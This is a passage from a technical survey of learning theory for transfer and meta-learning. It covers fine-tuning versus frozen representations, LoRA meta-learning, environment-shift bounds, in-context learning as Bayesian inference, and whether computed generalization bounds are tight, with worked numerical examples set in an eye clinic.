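Fine-tuning can remove the error floor of a frozen representation, but source training will have chosen the shared layers for use without fine-tuning. Chua, Lei and Lee prove in *How Fine-Tuning Allows for Effective Meta-Learning* that source training must sometimes account for the later fine-tuning. For certain families of tasks, a representation trained to stay frozen is no better on the target than having no source data, even if the learner fine-tunes it there.

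### Two objectives for the source tasks

As before, there are t source tasks with n labels each and a target task with m labels. Each task s has its own head w_s on top of a representation with weights θ. Chua and colleagues compare two ways of choosing the representation. The first, AdaptRep, looks for a starting point θ₀ from which every task needs only a small change:

min over θ₀ of (1/t)·Σ [ min over w_s and θ_s, with ‖θ_s − θ₀‖ ≤ δ₀, of R̂_s(w_s, θ_s) ]

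R̂_s is the empirical risk on source task s, and δ₀ is the largest allowed distance between θ_s and θ₀. On the target, the learner again searches within δ₀ of θ₀ and fits a new head. The second objective, FrozenRep, sets every θ_s equal to θ₀, so only the heads differ between tasks. The rates for frozen representations in the earlier section came from this objective.

AdaptRep is related to MAML, but it limits how far the weights can move instead of the number of gradient steps per task. It also does not split each task's data into support and query sets.

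### The price of a small change

In the linear case the representation is a matrix B that turns d inputs into k features. The true coefficients of a task are

θ = B·w + a

where w is the task's head and a is its own adjustment, a vector of length at most δ₀. The inputs have covariance matrix Σ, and the labels carry normal noise of variance σ². The source heads must again cover all k features roughly evenly. Up to constants and logarithms, the excess target risk of AdaptRep is then at most the smaller of σ²d/m, the rate for training from scratch, and

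σ²·k/m + σ·δ₀·√(tr Σ/m) + k·r_S

The first term pays for the head. The second pays for the adjustment, and tr Σ is the sum of the variances of the d inputs. The third is the error left over from source training, with

r_S = σ²·kd/(nt) + σ·δ₀·√(‖Σ‖·kd/(nt)) + σ²·k/n + σ·δ₀·√(tr Σ/n)

where ‖Σ‖ is the largest variance in any direction. The last two terms of r_S do not shrink with more source tasks, because each task has to learn its own head and adjustment from its own n labels. If the target sample is large enough, the learner can also correct errors in the source representation. In that version of the bound k·r_S disappears, and the adjustment term is multiplied by a factor that falls to 1 as the source data grows.

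The input covariance Σ matters as much as δ₀. In their main example, Chua and colleagues give the inputs variance 1 in k directions and k/d in the others, so tr Σ is about 2k however large d is. If the variance were 1 in every direction, tr Σ would be d. The table compares the rates for d = 1,000, k = 10, σ = 1 and unlimited source data.

| Target labels | From scratch | AdaptRep, their covariance, δ₀ = 1 | AdaptRep, equal variances, δ₀ = 1 | AdaptRep, equal variances, δ₀ = 0.1 |
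|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.71 | 0.076 |
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 0.046 | 0.32 | 0.033 |
| 100,000 | 0.010 | 0.014 | 0.10 | 0.010 |

With their covariance, AdaptRep has the better rate up to about 49,000 target labels. With equal variances and δ₀ = 1, it has no advantage at any sample size the theorem covers, because the theorem requires m to be well above d. So the theorem also doesn't cover a clinic with 200 photographs, unless the clinic describes each photograph by far fewer than 200 numbers.

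Finite source data also affects the comparison. A hundred source tasks with 10,000 labels each satisfy the conditions under which Chua and colleagues state the advantage, but those conditions treat k as a constant. With k = 10 and their covariance, k·r_S is about 1.6, compared with 0.10 for training from scratch on 10,000 target labels. Averaged over many possible targets, the factor k drops out, but the source term is still 0.16.

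### How a frozen objective can miss what the tasks share

The lower bound uses the same covariance. Each task has the coefficients

θ = √(d/(2k))·B·w + a

where w and a have length 1. The shared part, B·w, uses only low-variance inputs, and the adjustment a uses only the k high-variance ones. With d = 1,000 and k = 10, the shared coefficients have length 7.1, but their inputs vary so little that they contribute a variance of only 0.5 to the labels. The adjustment contributes 1.

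FrozenRep has k features to spend and reduces its prediction error most by spending them on the adjustment. Chua and colleagues prove that with unlimited source tasks and labels, it learns exactly the k high-variance directions. It would learn these directions whatever B is, so the result contains no information about B. The learner then has to find the shared part among the other d − k directions using target labels alone. For any method that starts from this representation, the worst-case excess risk is at least of order

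σ²·d/m

The lower bound holds even if the method adds any correction to all d coefficients, so it also covers fine-tuning on the target. The difference between the two methods therefore comes from the source objective. AdaptRep can align its features with B because the small change it allows each task can account for the adjustment. When AdaptRep's conditions on the source data hold and k is constant, its excess risk is at most of order σ/√m.

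Chua and colleagues describe a gap that widens as m grows. This is true if d grows in proportion to m, because the frozen rate d/m then stays constant while 1/√m falls. For a fixed number of inputs, the table instead shows the gap closing as target labels are added, until training from scratch is just as good.

The example also depends on the frozen representation having only 10 features. All its tasks lie in 2k directions, the k columns of B and the k high-variance inputs, so a frozen representation with 20 features would fit every task exactly. With unlimited source data, its excess risk would be of order 20/m, or 0.002 at 10,000 target labels, compared with 0.046 for AdaptRep. The theorem shows that adaptation beats a frozen representation of the same width, but in this example a frozen representation twice as wide does better than both.

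### Networks and classification

For general classes of predictors, Chua and colleagues bound the excess risk, averaged over target tasks, by the sum of three errors. Two of these, optimisation and estimation error, have the same meaning as in Asiaee's bound for adapters.

- Optimisation error is small if the network's output is nearly linear in its weights over the allowed distance.
- Estimation error typically falls as the size of the allowed change divided by √m.
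- Representation error comes from the source stage. One part falls as 1/√(nt), because all tasks help to find the starting point, and another as 1/√n, because each task learns its own change. The diversity condition converts this source error into target error, and now compares tasks after adaptation.

For logistic regression, the standard model for yes/no labels, the bound becomes

(1/δ)·[ r·√(k/m) + δ₀·√(tr Σ/m) + r·√(kd/(nt)) ]

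where r limits the length of the heads and δ is the failure probability. Take r = 1, δ₀ = 0.1, equal variances, 10,000 target labels and the hundred source tasks from before. The bracket is then 0.16. At δ = 0.05 the factor 1/δ multiplies it by 20, which gives 3.3. A model that always answers "50%" has a logistic loss of 0.69, so the bound is vacuous before any constants are included.

The result for networks with one hidden layer has a target term that falls as k/√m and does not depend on the number of inputs. It holds for networks whose output is multiplied by a large constant β. The weights then need to move only by an amount of order 1/β to fit a new task, and over that distance the network behaves like a linear model. The analysis does not cover networks that learn substantially new features on the target task. It also requires an activation function with bounded curvature, which excludes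 ReLU.

Chua and colleagues prove a separate gap for ReLU units in the limit of very large β. They rebuild the linear tasks from pairs of ReLU units, which can reproduce a linear function because max(u, 0) − max(−u, 0) = u. With m proportional to d, FrozenRep's excess risk again stays constant in the worst case, while AdaptRep's falls as 1/√m. The labels are still linear functions of the inputs, so the result extends the argument to a new type of network more than to a new type of task.

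Chua and colleagues checked the linear example in a simulation with k = 2 and σ = 2. Both methods trained on 1,000 source tasks with 10d labels each, and d grew in proportion to the number of target labels. They ran each method from ten random starts, kept the best run, and measured its excess risk on the worst target task, averaged over 1,000 target samples. Only AdaptRep found the shared directions. Its excess risk was also much lower than FrozenRep's, and the gap grew with m. The simulation confirms the theorem on the family of tasks built for the theorem but provides no evidence about natural tasks.

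### Does source training have to anticipate fine-tuning?

The guarantee for AdaptRep assumes that some starting point lies within δ₀ of every task and that the learner knows δ₀, which it needs to set the strength of its penalties. It also assumes that the learner solves the source objective exactly, although this objective is non-convex and gradient methods may stop at a poor solution. The analysis covers optimisation on the target task but not on the source tasks.

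Tian, Gu and Feng (2023), in *Learning from Similar Linear Representations*, remove some of these assumptions for linear tasks whose representations differ by at most an angle h, which plays the role of δ₀. Their spectral method has four steps:

1. Fit each task separately by least squares.
2. Put the coefficient vectors side by side in a matrix, after shortening unusually long ones so that outlier tasks do little damage.
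3. Take the k strongest directions of this matrix as the shared representation, and fit a head for each task.
4. Refit all d coefficients of each task, with a penalty for moving away from the result of step 3.

The spectral method doesn't need to know h or use non-convex optimisation, and it never does worse than separate training, up to constants and logarithms. Without outlier tasks, its error matches a lower bound that Tian and colleagues prove for every method. When d/m is above h², differences between representations unavoidably add about h² to the squared error, and the spectral method adds no more than that. The AdaptRep bound adds at least h·√(d/m), the geometric mean of h² and d/m. For h = 0.1, d = 1,000 and 10,000 labels per task, h² is 0.01 and h·√(d/m) is 0.032. Since a geometric mean lies between its two numbers, the AdaptRep bound never improves on the better of two simple options,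 either ignoring the differences or training from scratch.

This calculation holds when all input variances lie between fixed constants, and the example of Chua and colleagues violates that condition. With unlimited source data, the spectral method would still find B there, because it ranks directions by the size of the coefficients, and the squared length of the shared part is 50 times that of the adjustment in the numerical example. FrozenRep chooses the adjustment because it ranks directions by their effect on predictions. Source training therefore has to allow for differences between tasks, but it can do so without simulating the fine-tuning.

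### Combining source models before fine-tuning

AdaptRep needs the source data, but Singh and Diggavi (2023), in *Representation Transfer Learning via Multiple Pre-trained models for Linear Regression*, study a learner that has only the trained source models, each with its own representation, and fewer target labels than input dimensions. They object that the analysis of AdaptRep needs a target sample that grows with d, which is impractical when labels are few. Their method has two phases, each using separate target samples.

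In the first phase, the learner collects the features of all source models into one representation with q independent directions and fits a head to m₁ target labels. With enough source data, the excess risk is of order

σ²·q/m₁ + ε²

where ε² is the average squared error of the best predictor built from the true source features. This is the error floor of a frozen representation. In the second phase, gradient descent starts from this model and adjusts all d coefficients until it fits another m₂ labels exactly, as in the linear analysis by Shachaf and colleagues.

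Up to constants and logarithms, the bound for the finished model is

(tr Σ/(λ·m₂))·(σ²·q/m₁ + ε²) + a noise term

where λ is the smallest variance in any direction. The noise term is small if the variance of the inputs is spread over many more than m₂ directions. Singh and Diggavi show that the total can be far below the from-scratch rate σ²·d/m, where m = m₁ + m₂. But tr Σ is at least d·λ, so the factor in front is at least d/m₂, which is above 1 whenever there are fewer labels than inputs. The bound after fine-tuning is therefore always worse than the bound before it.

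An example shows the size of the effect. Take 10,000 inputs with equal variances, 200 labels in each phase, q = 10, σ = 1 and ε² = 0.1. The first phase gives 0.15. The second gives about 7.5, which beats the from-scratch rate of 25 but is 50 times worse than stopping after the first phase. For normally distributed inputs, the true excess risk after the second phase can be calculated exactly. If the first phase leaves an excess risk of e, it is

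(1 − m₂/d)·e + σ²·m₂/(d − m₂ − 1)

which is 0.17 here. Fine-tuning removes 2% of the remaining error but adds more noise than that. It helps only if e exceeds roughly the noise variance, because fitting every label exactly also fits the noise. A penalty for leaving the first-phase model, as in hypothesis transfer, would limit the damage.

### Training for low-rank adapters

Block, Srinivasan and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-Learning Adaptable Foundation Models*, ask the same question about LoRA. In their model the inputs and outputs are d-dimensional, and the true matrix for task s is a common matrix A plus a rank-k correction U_sU_sᵀ. They compare two ways of training on t source tasks. Standard retraining fits a single matrix to all the tasks, without separate heads. The meta-learning objective fits a common matrix and a separate rank-k adapter for each task, just as AdaptRep fits a small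 change for each task.

With unlimited source data, standard retraining returns A plus the average of all the corrections. That average has rank kt, so a new task differs from the retrained matrix by a matrix of rank k(t + 1), but from A by one of only rank k. The meta-learning objective recovers A exactly if there are at least three source tasks and the learner finds the global minimum. A later version, *Meta-Learning Provably Learns Adaptable Foundation Models*, gives rates for m target labels. The squared prediction error is of order k·d/m after meta-learning and k·t·d/m after standard retraining with an adapter large enough to reach the new task. With forty source tasks, that adapter needs 41 times the rank, and the error bound grows by the same factor. With a smaller adapter, some error remains however much target data there is.

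The claim that more source tasks make standard retraining worse depends on the form of the corrections. Each correction U_sU_sᵀ can only amplify directions, so the corrections do not cancel when averaged. If the entries of U_s are standard normal, the average correction approaches k times the identity matrix, and no low-rank adapter can undo that shift. If corrections were as likely to weaken a direction as to amplify it, their average would shrink towards zero, and standard retraining would come closer to A as tasks were added.

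Block and colleagues also make some progress on the optimisation problem, which the analysis of AdaptRep does not cover. With two source tasks, the meta-learning objective has no false minima (local minima that are not global), so a suitable local search finds a global minimum. But two tasks do not determine A uniquely, and the new task may need an adapter of rank 3k. With three or more tasks the solution is unique, but they constructed cases with false minima. In their simulations on random tasks, plain gradient descent almost never ended in one.

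*Provable Meta-Learning with Low-Rank Adaptations* (NeurIPS 2025) also tested the idea on RoBERTa-Large, a language model with 355 million weights. The data came from ConvAI2, a collection of conversations between invented characters, and each character was a task. The model had to pick the true next line of a conversation from 20 candidates. After training on ten characters, with 117 examples each on average, and adapting to ten new ones, the model trained with adapters chose correctly more often than the model retrained in the standard way. Both reported accuracies are probably somewhat too high, because each is the best the model reached on the held-out examples during training.

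## What happens when the new tasks differ in kind from the meta-training tasks?

The guarantees for meta-learners assume that the new task comes from the same environment as the source tasks. That assumption fails for a clinic that has labels for forty common conditions and now faces a rare one. Jose, Simeone and Durisi (2020), in *Transfer Meta-Learning*, therefore use a source environment for the meta-training tasks and a target environment for the new task. These environments are distributions over tasks instead of photographs, but as in domain adaptation, the bound needs a term for the distance between them.

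### A divergence between environments

The meta-learner sees t source tasks with n labelled examples each and chooses something for all tasks to share, such as starting weights. Call this choice U. The meta-learner can compute the average training error on the source tasks, and the theorem limits the gap between this figure and the transfer risk in the target environment. For a loss between 0 and 1, the gap, averaged over random draws of the data, is at most

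(1/t)·Σ √( (D + I(U; Sᵢ)) / 2 ) + a within-task term

Sᵢ is the sample from source task i, and the mutual information I(U; Sᵢ) measures how much U depends on that one sample, which should shrink as t grows. The within-task term measures how much the adapted model depends on single examples of the new task, and it should shrink as n grows. D is the KL divergence between the source and target environments' distributions over a whole labelled sample. D does not shrink with t, so even with unlimited source tasks the bound allows a gap of √(D/2).

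Suppose some eye diseases show up as lesions and others in the blood vessels, and every sample is large enough to reveal its kind. Lesion tasks make up 90% of the source environment and half of the target environment. Then D = 0.9·ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1·ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.37, and the bound allows a gap of 0.43. If the shared starting weights lead to a risk of 0.05 on lesion tasks and 0.25 on vessel tasks, the transfer risk rises only from 0.07 to 0.15. In the worst case, with a risk of 0 on one kind and 1 on the other, it would rise by 0.40, so the bound is nearly tight for this shift.

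In the Ben-David bound, the HΔH-divergence covers differences in the inputs and the joint error covers differences in the labels. D covers both because it compares labelled samples. But like the total variation distance, it also counts differences that don't affect the learner. If each environment contains a single task and the learner does not adapt, the theorem reduces to an ordinary transfer bound with the KL divergence between labelled source and target examples.

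D is infinite if the source environment produces samples that never occur in the target environment. If half the source tasks are lesion tasks and the clinic has only lesion tasks, the source covers everything the clinic needs, yet the bound is useless. D also tends to grow with the number of labels per task, since larger samples make the two environments easier to tell apart. In the paper's worked example, each task is to predict a yes/no outcome with its own probability of "yes", which averages 0.17 in the source environment and 0.44 in the target environment. With one observation per task, D is 0.17 and the shift term is 0.30. With unlimited observations, D is 2.33 and the shift term is 1.08, which is vacuous. With unlimited source data, the learner's actual gap is about 0.15.

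To estimate D, the clinic needs labelled samples from several tasks in the target environment, since a whole task counts as one observation. Unlabelled photographs, which were enough for the HΔH-divergence, are not enough here. Jose and colleagues note that numerical methods can estimate such quantities from finite samples. This is realistic when a sample can be reduced to a count, as in their example, but much less realistic when a sample is 200 photographs. If the clinic already has such target tasks, it can estimate D before the next one arrives. The theorem also allows the new task's labels to have new meanings, because the learner trains on them.

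The clinic can also use those target tasks for meta-training, by giving weight α to the average error on source tasks and 1 − α to the average error on target tasks. The shift term is then multiplied by α. In a simulation with 23 tasks, 40% of them from the source environment, the best α lay between 0 and 1, and the corresponding bound on the excess risk accurately predicted that value. The paper also has a PAC-Bayes version, which replaces D with the logarithm of how much more likely each source task is in the source environment than in the target environment. That version is a poor guide to α because its environment term is smallest when α equals the source's share of the tasks, however different the two environments are.

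*An Information-Theoretic Analysis of OOD Generalization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a bound of the same form for reinforcement learning, where the learner acts by trial and error. The bound includes a mismatch term that disappears when there is no shift between training and target tasks, and another term that remains even with infinitely many training tasks. More training tasks may not help in this setting unless enough of them are relevant to the target environment.

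### Rehearsing on the source

If the clinic has no data from the target at all, it can hold out one source domain at a time as a stand-in. Yeom, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions*, analyse this for domains that share one label set. They bound the risk on the unseen domain by the source risk plus two terms:

- For each class, the change in its frequency times the source risk on that class, summed over classes.
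- A Lipschitz constant times the average Wasserstein distance between the features of the same class in the two domains.

In the earlier case, 10% of the hospital's patients and 30% of the clinic's need a referral. A network that misses 30% of the patients who need one and wrongly refers 5% of healthy patients has a risk of 0.075 at the hospital. The change in frequencies adds 0.07, so the bound on the clinic's risk is 0.145 if diseased eyes look the same at both places and healthy eyes do too. The true risk at the clinic is 0.125.

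The clinic may know its referral rate in advance, but it can't compute the Wasserstein term without labelled photographs from the unseen domain. Yeom and colleagues replace the distance with a training loss, a measure of scatter, and the diameter of the feature space. A Wasserstein distance cannot exceed that diameter, so the replacement is no tighter than the diameter alone. Training on the loss may be sensible, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it reduces the shift.

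### In-context learning as meta-learning

A large language model can adapt to a new task without changing its weights. Given a prompt with a few labelled examples and a new input, the model predicts the missing label. This is called in-context learning. It is a form of meta-learning because pre-training on many tasks fixes a procedure that turns a sample into a predictor, and the prompt supplies the sample. The transfer risk is the expected loss on prompts from new tasks.

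*In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (Wakayama and Suzuki, 2026) studies prompts whose labels are the values of a random function plus noise. The function comes from one of several families, such as linear functions. The model is a simplified transformer, the type of network behind language models, that pays equal attention to every example. One feedforward ReLU network turns each example into q features, the model averages these over the prompt, and a second feedforward ReLU network predicts the label from the average and the new input.

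For the squared loss, the risk splits exactly into two parts:

risk = Bayes gap + posterior variance

The best possible prediction is the average of all the functions' values, weighted by how probable each function is given the examples in the prompt. The Bayes gap is the mean squared difference between the model's prediction and this best one. The posterior variance is the remaining uncertainty about the function's value, which no model can reduce, however much pre-training it has had. Suppose the label is w·x plus noise of variance 1, where w is standard normal and the inputs are 1 or −1. After m examples, the posterior variance is 1/(m + 1), which is 0.5 for one example and 0.09 for ten.

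Pre-training does reduce the Bayes gap. With t prompts of n examples each, the gap is at most, up to constants and logarithms,

q^(−2a/d) + q/(n·t) + 1/t

Here d is the number of inputs plus one, and a (at most 1) measures how smooth the best predictor is. With ten inputs, a = 1, a million prompts of 100 examples and the best choice of q, this is about 0.09. Halving it would take about 90 times as much data. In experiments with a standard GPT-2-style transformer, a formula that combined n and t explained 91% of the variation in the gap, while formulas that used only n or only t explained 3% or less.

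The posterior variance also depends on whether pre-training included the right kind of task. Wakayama and Suzuki bound it by the lowest worst-case risk for the true family plus an error for identifying that family. This error falls exponentially with the number of examples in the prompt, and part of it is proportional to (1 − π)/π, where π is the true family's share of the pre-training prompts. A few more examples can therefore make up for a family being rare. If each example gives at least one nat of evidence against every wrong family, making the true family a thousand times rarer requires about 14 more examples. If pre-training never included the family, π is zero and the bound is infinite.

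### Prompts that differ from those in pre-training

The same paper covers one kind of shift, in which the inputs in the prompt have a new distribution while the functions and the noise stay the same. The best predictor is then unchanged, because the way inputs are chosen carries no information about the function. But the model may imitate that predictor badly on unfamiliar inputs. The Bayes gap changes by at most

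2·(B + B′)·(L + Λ)·W

B and B′ limit the size of the model's predictions and of the true functions, and L and Λ limit how sharply the best predictor and the model respond to changes in the prompt. W is the Wasserstein distance between pre-training prompts and new ones, averaged over prompt lengths. If all predictions and function values lie between −1 and 1, L + Λ = 5, and W = 0.01, then the gap changes by at most 0.20.

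The posterior variance can also change, because inputs near zero would give little information about w in the example above, but this variance does not depend on how the model was trained. If the clinic is right to assume that the functions are unchanged, it can judge the shift from unlabelled inputs before the new task arrives. It usually cannot compute L. The theorem does not cover new labelling rules.

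Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models*, let the tasks themselves change. They measure the shift with a lifted Wasserstein distance, which pairs tasks from the source environment with tasks from the target environment as cheaply as possible. The cost of a pair is the ordinary Wasserstein distance between the labelled examples of the two tasks. Let L₁ limit how fast the loss changes with the prediction and the label, and L₂ how fast the prediction changes with the prompt and the new input. Moving from one environment to the other then changes the risk by at most C times the lifted distance W, where

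C = L₁·(L₂ + √2·max(1, L₂))

For a model pre-trained on t tasks with n examples each and given m examples in the prompt, the excess risk in the target environment is at most, up to constants in the first four terms,

t^(−1/s) + n^(−1/d) + m^(−1/d) + 1/n + 2·C·W

where d is the number of inputs and outputs together and s measures the complexity of the source environment. The factor 2 is there because the shift affects both the trained model and the best model it is compared with.

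Suppose the target tasks are the source tasks with every output raised by 0.05. The lifted distance is then at most 0.05, and with L₁ = L₂ = 1 the last term is at most 0.24. For the same shift, D could be infinite if no source task has such outputs. The lifted distance is also unaffected by changes the source environment already contains. For example, in Amit and Meir's environment of randomly shuffled labels, shuffling the labels once more gives the same environment, so W is zero.

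The other terms shrink very slowly as examples are added. With ten inputs and one output, m^(−1/11) is 0.66 for 100 examples in the prompt and 0.28 for a million. The result is therefore more useful for showing how the risk depends on the shift than as a guarantee for a particular model. Estimating W, like estimating D, takes labelled samples from several target tasks. The labelling rule may be new, but the labels must belong to the same output space, because otherwise the distance between examples is undefined.

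### Retrieving examples for the prompt

The examples in a prompt need not come from the new task. A common practice is to search a large labelled collection for the examples most similar to the new input and put those in the prompt. The clinic might retrieve the hospital's photographs that look most like the eye being examined. Earlier theories of this practice assumed that the collection and the new input share a linear labelling rule. *Retrieval-Based In-Context Learning* (Zhu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption and treats retrieval as domain adaptation, with the collection as the source and the new inputs as the target.

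They start from how strongly each domain favours one label. Suppose that, among photographs of a certain appearance, 90% need referral at the clinic and 70% at the hospital. The hospital's margin over a coin toss is 0.2 and the clinic's is 0.4, so the relative signal strength is 0.5. If the two places favour opposite labels, it is zero. Three constants then describe the shift:

- κ is the signal strength above which the source counts as reliable for an input.
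- ε is the largest allowed share of target inputs for which the source is not reliable.
- λ is the largest factor by which the frequency of an input may differ between source and target, in either direction.

For every classifier,

target excess risk ≤ ε + (λ/κ) · source excess risk

Each excess risk is measured against the best possible classifier for its own domain. On the reliable inputs, the two domains have the same best answer, and a mistake adds at most 1/κ times as much excess risk on the target as on the source. These inputs are also at most λ times as common on the target, so they contribute at most λ/κ times the source excess risk. The unreliable inputs add at most ε, since the excess risk on them is at most 1. With ε = 0.05, λ = 2, κ = 0.5 and a source excess risk of 0.02, the target excess risk is at most 0.13.

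Here λ compares only how common the inputs are in the two domains, and it equals 1 when the input distributions match. It is not the joint error in the Ben-David bound. Disagreement about labels enters through ε and κ. The clinic can estimate λ from unlabelled photographs, but ε and κ depend on its own labels. The theorem allows the labelling rule to change, but both domains must use the same two labels.

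No amount of source data can remove the effect of ε. Zhu and colleagues prove that every method that learns only from the collection has an excess risk of at least ε/2 on some pair of domains that meets the conditions. As with the two clinics with identical data, the collection does not show which label the target favours where the source is unreliable.

Retrieval is still attractive for short prompts. The paper models the language model as a majority vote among nearby examples. If labels follow a smooth rule on ten features and few inputs lie close to the decision boundary, the bound falls roughly as m^(−1/6) for m random examples from the clinic and as ε + 1/m for m retrieved examples. For m = 16, these rates are 0.63 and ε + 0.06, before constants. But the faster rate requires a collection on the order of m⁶ examples, or about 17 million for m = 16. In a test on sentiment ratings, examples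 retrieved from a person's own ratings clearly beat random examples from the same person. The advantage shrank and eventually reversed as the collection included more ratings by other people.

### Placing a new disease among the old ones

The bounds so far limit the damage from a shift. Mäkinen, Loría and Kaski (2026), in *Bayesian Meta-Learning with Expert Feedback for Task-Shift Adaptation through Causal Embeddings*, try to reduce it by choosing a different prior for each task. Every source disease gets a position z, a short list of numbers that summarises its causal mechanism. The prior for the weights of a task is a normal distribution with variance σ², centred on

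θ + W·z

where θ is common to all tasks and the matrix W turns positions into weights. Diseases with similar mechanisms thus start from similar weights. An ordinary Bayesian meta-learner would use θ for all of them.

A new disease has no position yet, and the method finds one without data from it. An expert answers questions such as whether the new disease is more like asthma or more like heart failure, and a statistical model infers the position from the answers. There are then three distances to consider. ε_OOD is the distance from the true position of the new disease to the average source position. ε_causal is the error that causal analysis would make in finding the true position, and ε_expert is the further error from relying on the expert. The main theorem states that if

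ε_expert + ε_causal ≤ C·ε_OOD

then the prior built from positions causes no more negative transfer than the shared prior. It assumes that the best weights for the new disease are exactly θ + W·z, that the risk rises with the distance from them, and that adaptation reduces this distance by a limited range of factors. If adaptation leaves between 20% and 40% of the initial distance, C is 0.2/0.4 = 0.5. The new prior then has an advantage if it starts at most half as far from the best weights as the shared prior does.

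The paper's step from weights back to positions assumes that W is well-conditioned. Strictly, C must also be divided by the ratio of W's largest stretch to its smallest, so a ratio of 5 lowers C from 0.5 to 0.1. The condition is also hardest to meet for ordinary diseases, because even a small error in placing a disease close to the average position exceeds the allowance. For these diseases, the shared prior may be the safer choice.

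The theorem does not show that transfer beats training on the target alone. Suppose the risk is 0.10 without transfer, 0.20 with the shared prior and 0.18 with the new one. The theorem's conclusion holds, but both priors increase the risk. A companion result in the same paper bounds the "prior mismatch", which is the difference in risk between the new prior and one at the average source position, by a constant times the sum of the three distances. A method that ignored the positions would have zero mismatch, so a small mismatch is not evidence of a good prior.

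The clinic can estimate ε_OOD from the expert's answers before it has any data on the new disease. It can't check the other two errors, because the true position is unknown, and it doesn't know C. The result covers a new label, since each task is to predict a different disease, but it assumes the positions capture everything that distinguishes one disease from another.

Mäkinen and colleagues tested the method on health records from the UK Biobank with a simulated expert. The results for heart attacks illustrate the limits of the theorem. Training on the target alone gave an AUC of 0.704, and the shared prior gave 0.701. The priors placed by the expert did worse than both, with AUCs between 0.677 and 0.693 depending on how the positions were computed. When the positions came directly from a larger reference dataset instead of the expert, the AUC rose to between 0.705 and 0.714.

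## Do the bounds give usable numbers, and do they track measured transfer?

Most of the divergences and risks in the examples so far were invented. To use a bound, the clinic would have to evaluate it for a trained network and real photographs, and few researchers have done this. A loose bound can still help the clinic choose among, say, five source networks, because it can rank them correctly even if it overstates the risk of all five.

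### Domain adaptation bounds for image classifiers

In *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, Breitholtz and Johansson reviewed 25 published domain adaptation bounds. None of the 25 papers had computed its whole bound, and most of the bounds can't be computed for a neural network. Some need a maximum over all networks in the class, and approximating that maximum gives a value that is too low. Others contain the joint error λ or a similar term, which depends on target labels.

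Only three bounds had terms that a learner can estimate without target labels, and they assume covariate shift and overlap (every input that can occur in the target can also occur in the source). Two of the three measure capacity in a way that is intractable for networks, so Breitholtz and Johansson rebuilt those two as PAC-Bayes bounds. They then evaluated all three, along with the 2013 bound based on domain disagreement, which has a term that needs target labels.

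The most successful of the estimable bounds uses importance weighting. Each source example gets a weight w, which is how many times as common its input is in the target as in the source. Under the two assumptions, the weighted source risk equals the target risk. Let β be the largest weight, n the number of source labels and γ a number between 0 and 1 chosen in advance. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, for all posteriors Q,

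R_T(Q) ≤ R̂_w(Q)/γ + β·(KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ)) / (2γ(1 − γ)·n)

where R̂_w is the weighted empirical risk. The factor β appears because the PAC-Bayes theorem needs a loss between 0 and 1, while the weighted loss can be as high as β.

They built two tasks in which both assumptions hold. The first was to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9, using MNIST and MNIST-M, a version of MNIST with patches of photographs blended into the digits. In the source, one twelfth of the zeros came from MNIST-M, two twelfths of the ones, and so on up to ten twelfths of the nines. The target had the remaining images. The second task was to recognise chest X-rays with no finding. The source had 246,072 images, made up of the CheXpert collection and a fifth of ChestX-ray14, and the target was the other 89,696 images of ChestX-ray14. In both tasks β was about 11.

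The networks were a version of LeNet-5 (a small convolutional network), a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 600 units, and ResNet-50. With a prior that had seen no data, all four bounds were above 1 on both tasks, so they were vacuous. The main cause was the sample term, and the shift increased it. On the X-ray task, with γ = 0.5, δ = 0.05 and 30% of the source sample set aside, a KL divergence of 10,000 adds 1.28 to the bound, compared with 0.12 without the factor β.

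Setting aside some of the source data can give a better prior. Breitholtz and Johansson trained the network for one epoch on part of the source sample and centred the prior on the result. They then trained for five more epochs on the whole sample to get the posterior, and evaluated the bounds on the part not used for the prior. Several bounds dropped below 1. The domain disagreement bound was the tightest, but only because they computed it with the target labels it requires. The importance-weighting bound was nearly as tight and requires no target labels. The other two were looser. One multiplied the loss on every input by the largest weight, even where the input's own weight was small. The other included a distance between the raw images of the two domains, which stays the same however well the network learns.

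These were favourable conditions. Breitholtz and Johansson assumed that the weights are known exactly, but a clinic would have to estimate them, and a small error in the weights can change the bound a lot. The X-ray task was also easier than it looks. CheXpert images never occur in the target, so their weight is 0, and the 22,424 source images from ChestX-ray14 all have a weight of about 11. The weighted risk is therefore the error rate on those labelled ChestX-ray14 images, which come from the target's own distribution. If the engineer kept them for testing only, Hoeffding's inequality would give the target risk to within about 0.008, with no prior, posterior or weights. A clinic with only unlabelled photographs has no labelled target images to test on.

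Overlap holds by definition if the target is part of the source population, such as the women among all patients, but it often fails. For example, it does not hold for a well-known benchmark that transfers from photographs of house numbers to handwritten digits. Breitholtz and Johansson also cite work showing that two normal distributions with slightly different means lose their overlap as the number of dimensions grows.

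Breitholtz and Johansson tested whether the bounds could at least guide decisions during training. The bound and the target error reached their lowest values at different points, because the KL divergence keeps growing as the network moves away from the prior. The bounds were therefore not useful for deciding when to stop training. They did tend to be lower for architectures that did better on the target, but the comparison covered only three architectures, and Breitholtz and Johansson call the result inconclusive.

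### Computed bounds for meta-learners

For meta-learning, Farid and Majumdar report the first numerical values of a bound in *Generalization Bounds for Meta-Learning via PAC-Bayes and Uniform Stability*. The meta-learner chooses a distribution Q over starting weights, and a base learner such as gradient descent adapts them to each task. With probability at least 1 − δ over the t source tasks,

transfer risk(Q) ≤ average training loss after adaptation + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√t/δ)) / (2t) ) + β

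Here β is no longer a weight but the stability of the base learner, as in Maurer's bound, though measured by replacing one training example instead of deleting it. The proof has two steps:

1. As in Pentina and Lampert's proof, each source task with its sample counts as one observation, but the loss on it is now the training loss after adaptation. The PAC-Bayes theorem then limits the expected training loss on a new task.
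2. On average over samples, the true loss of a stable learner exceeds its training loss by at most β.

Only step 1 needs a PAC-Bayes bound. Pentina and Lampert needed such bounds at both levels, as did Amit and Meir, whose result was looser because of the union bound over tasks. Gradient descent with a few small steps has a small β, so the bound is smaller for starting weights from which adaptation is quick, which a meta-learner is meant to find. The bound also needs many tasks to be tight. With forty tasks and δ = 0.01, the square-root term is 0.30 even if Q equals P. With 10,000 tasks and a divergence of 50, it is 0.055.

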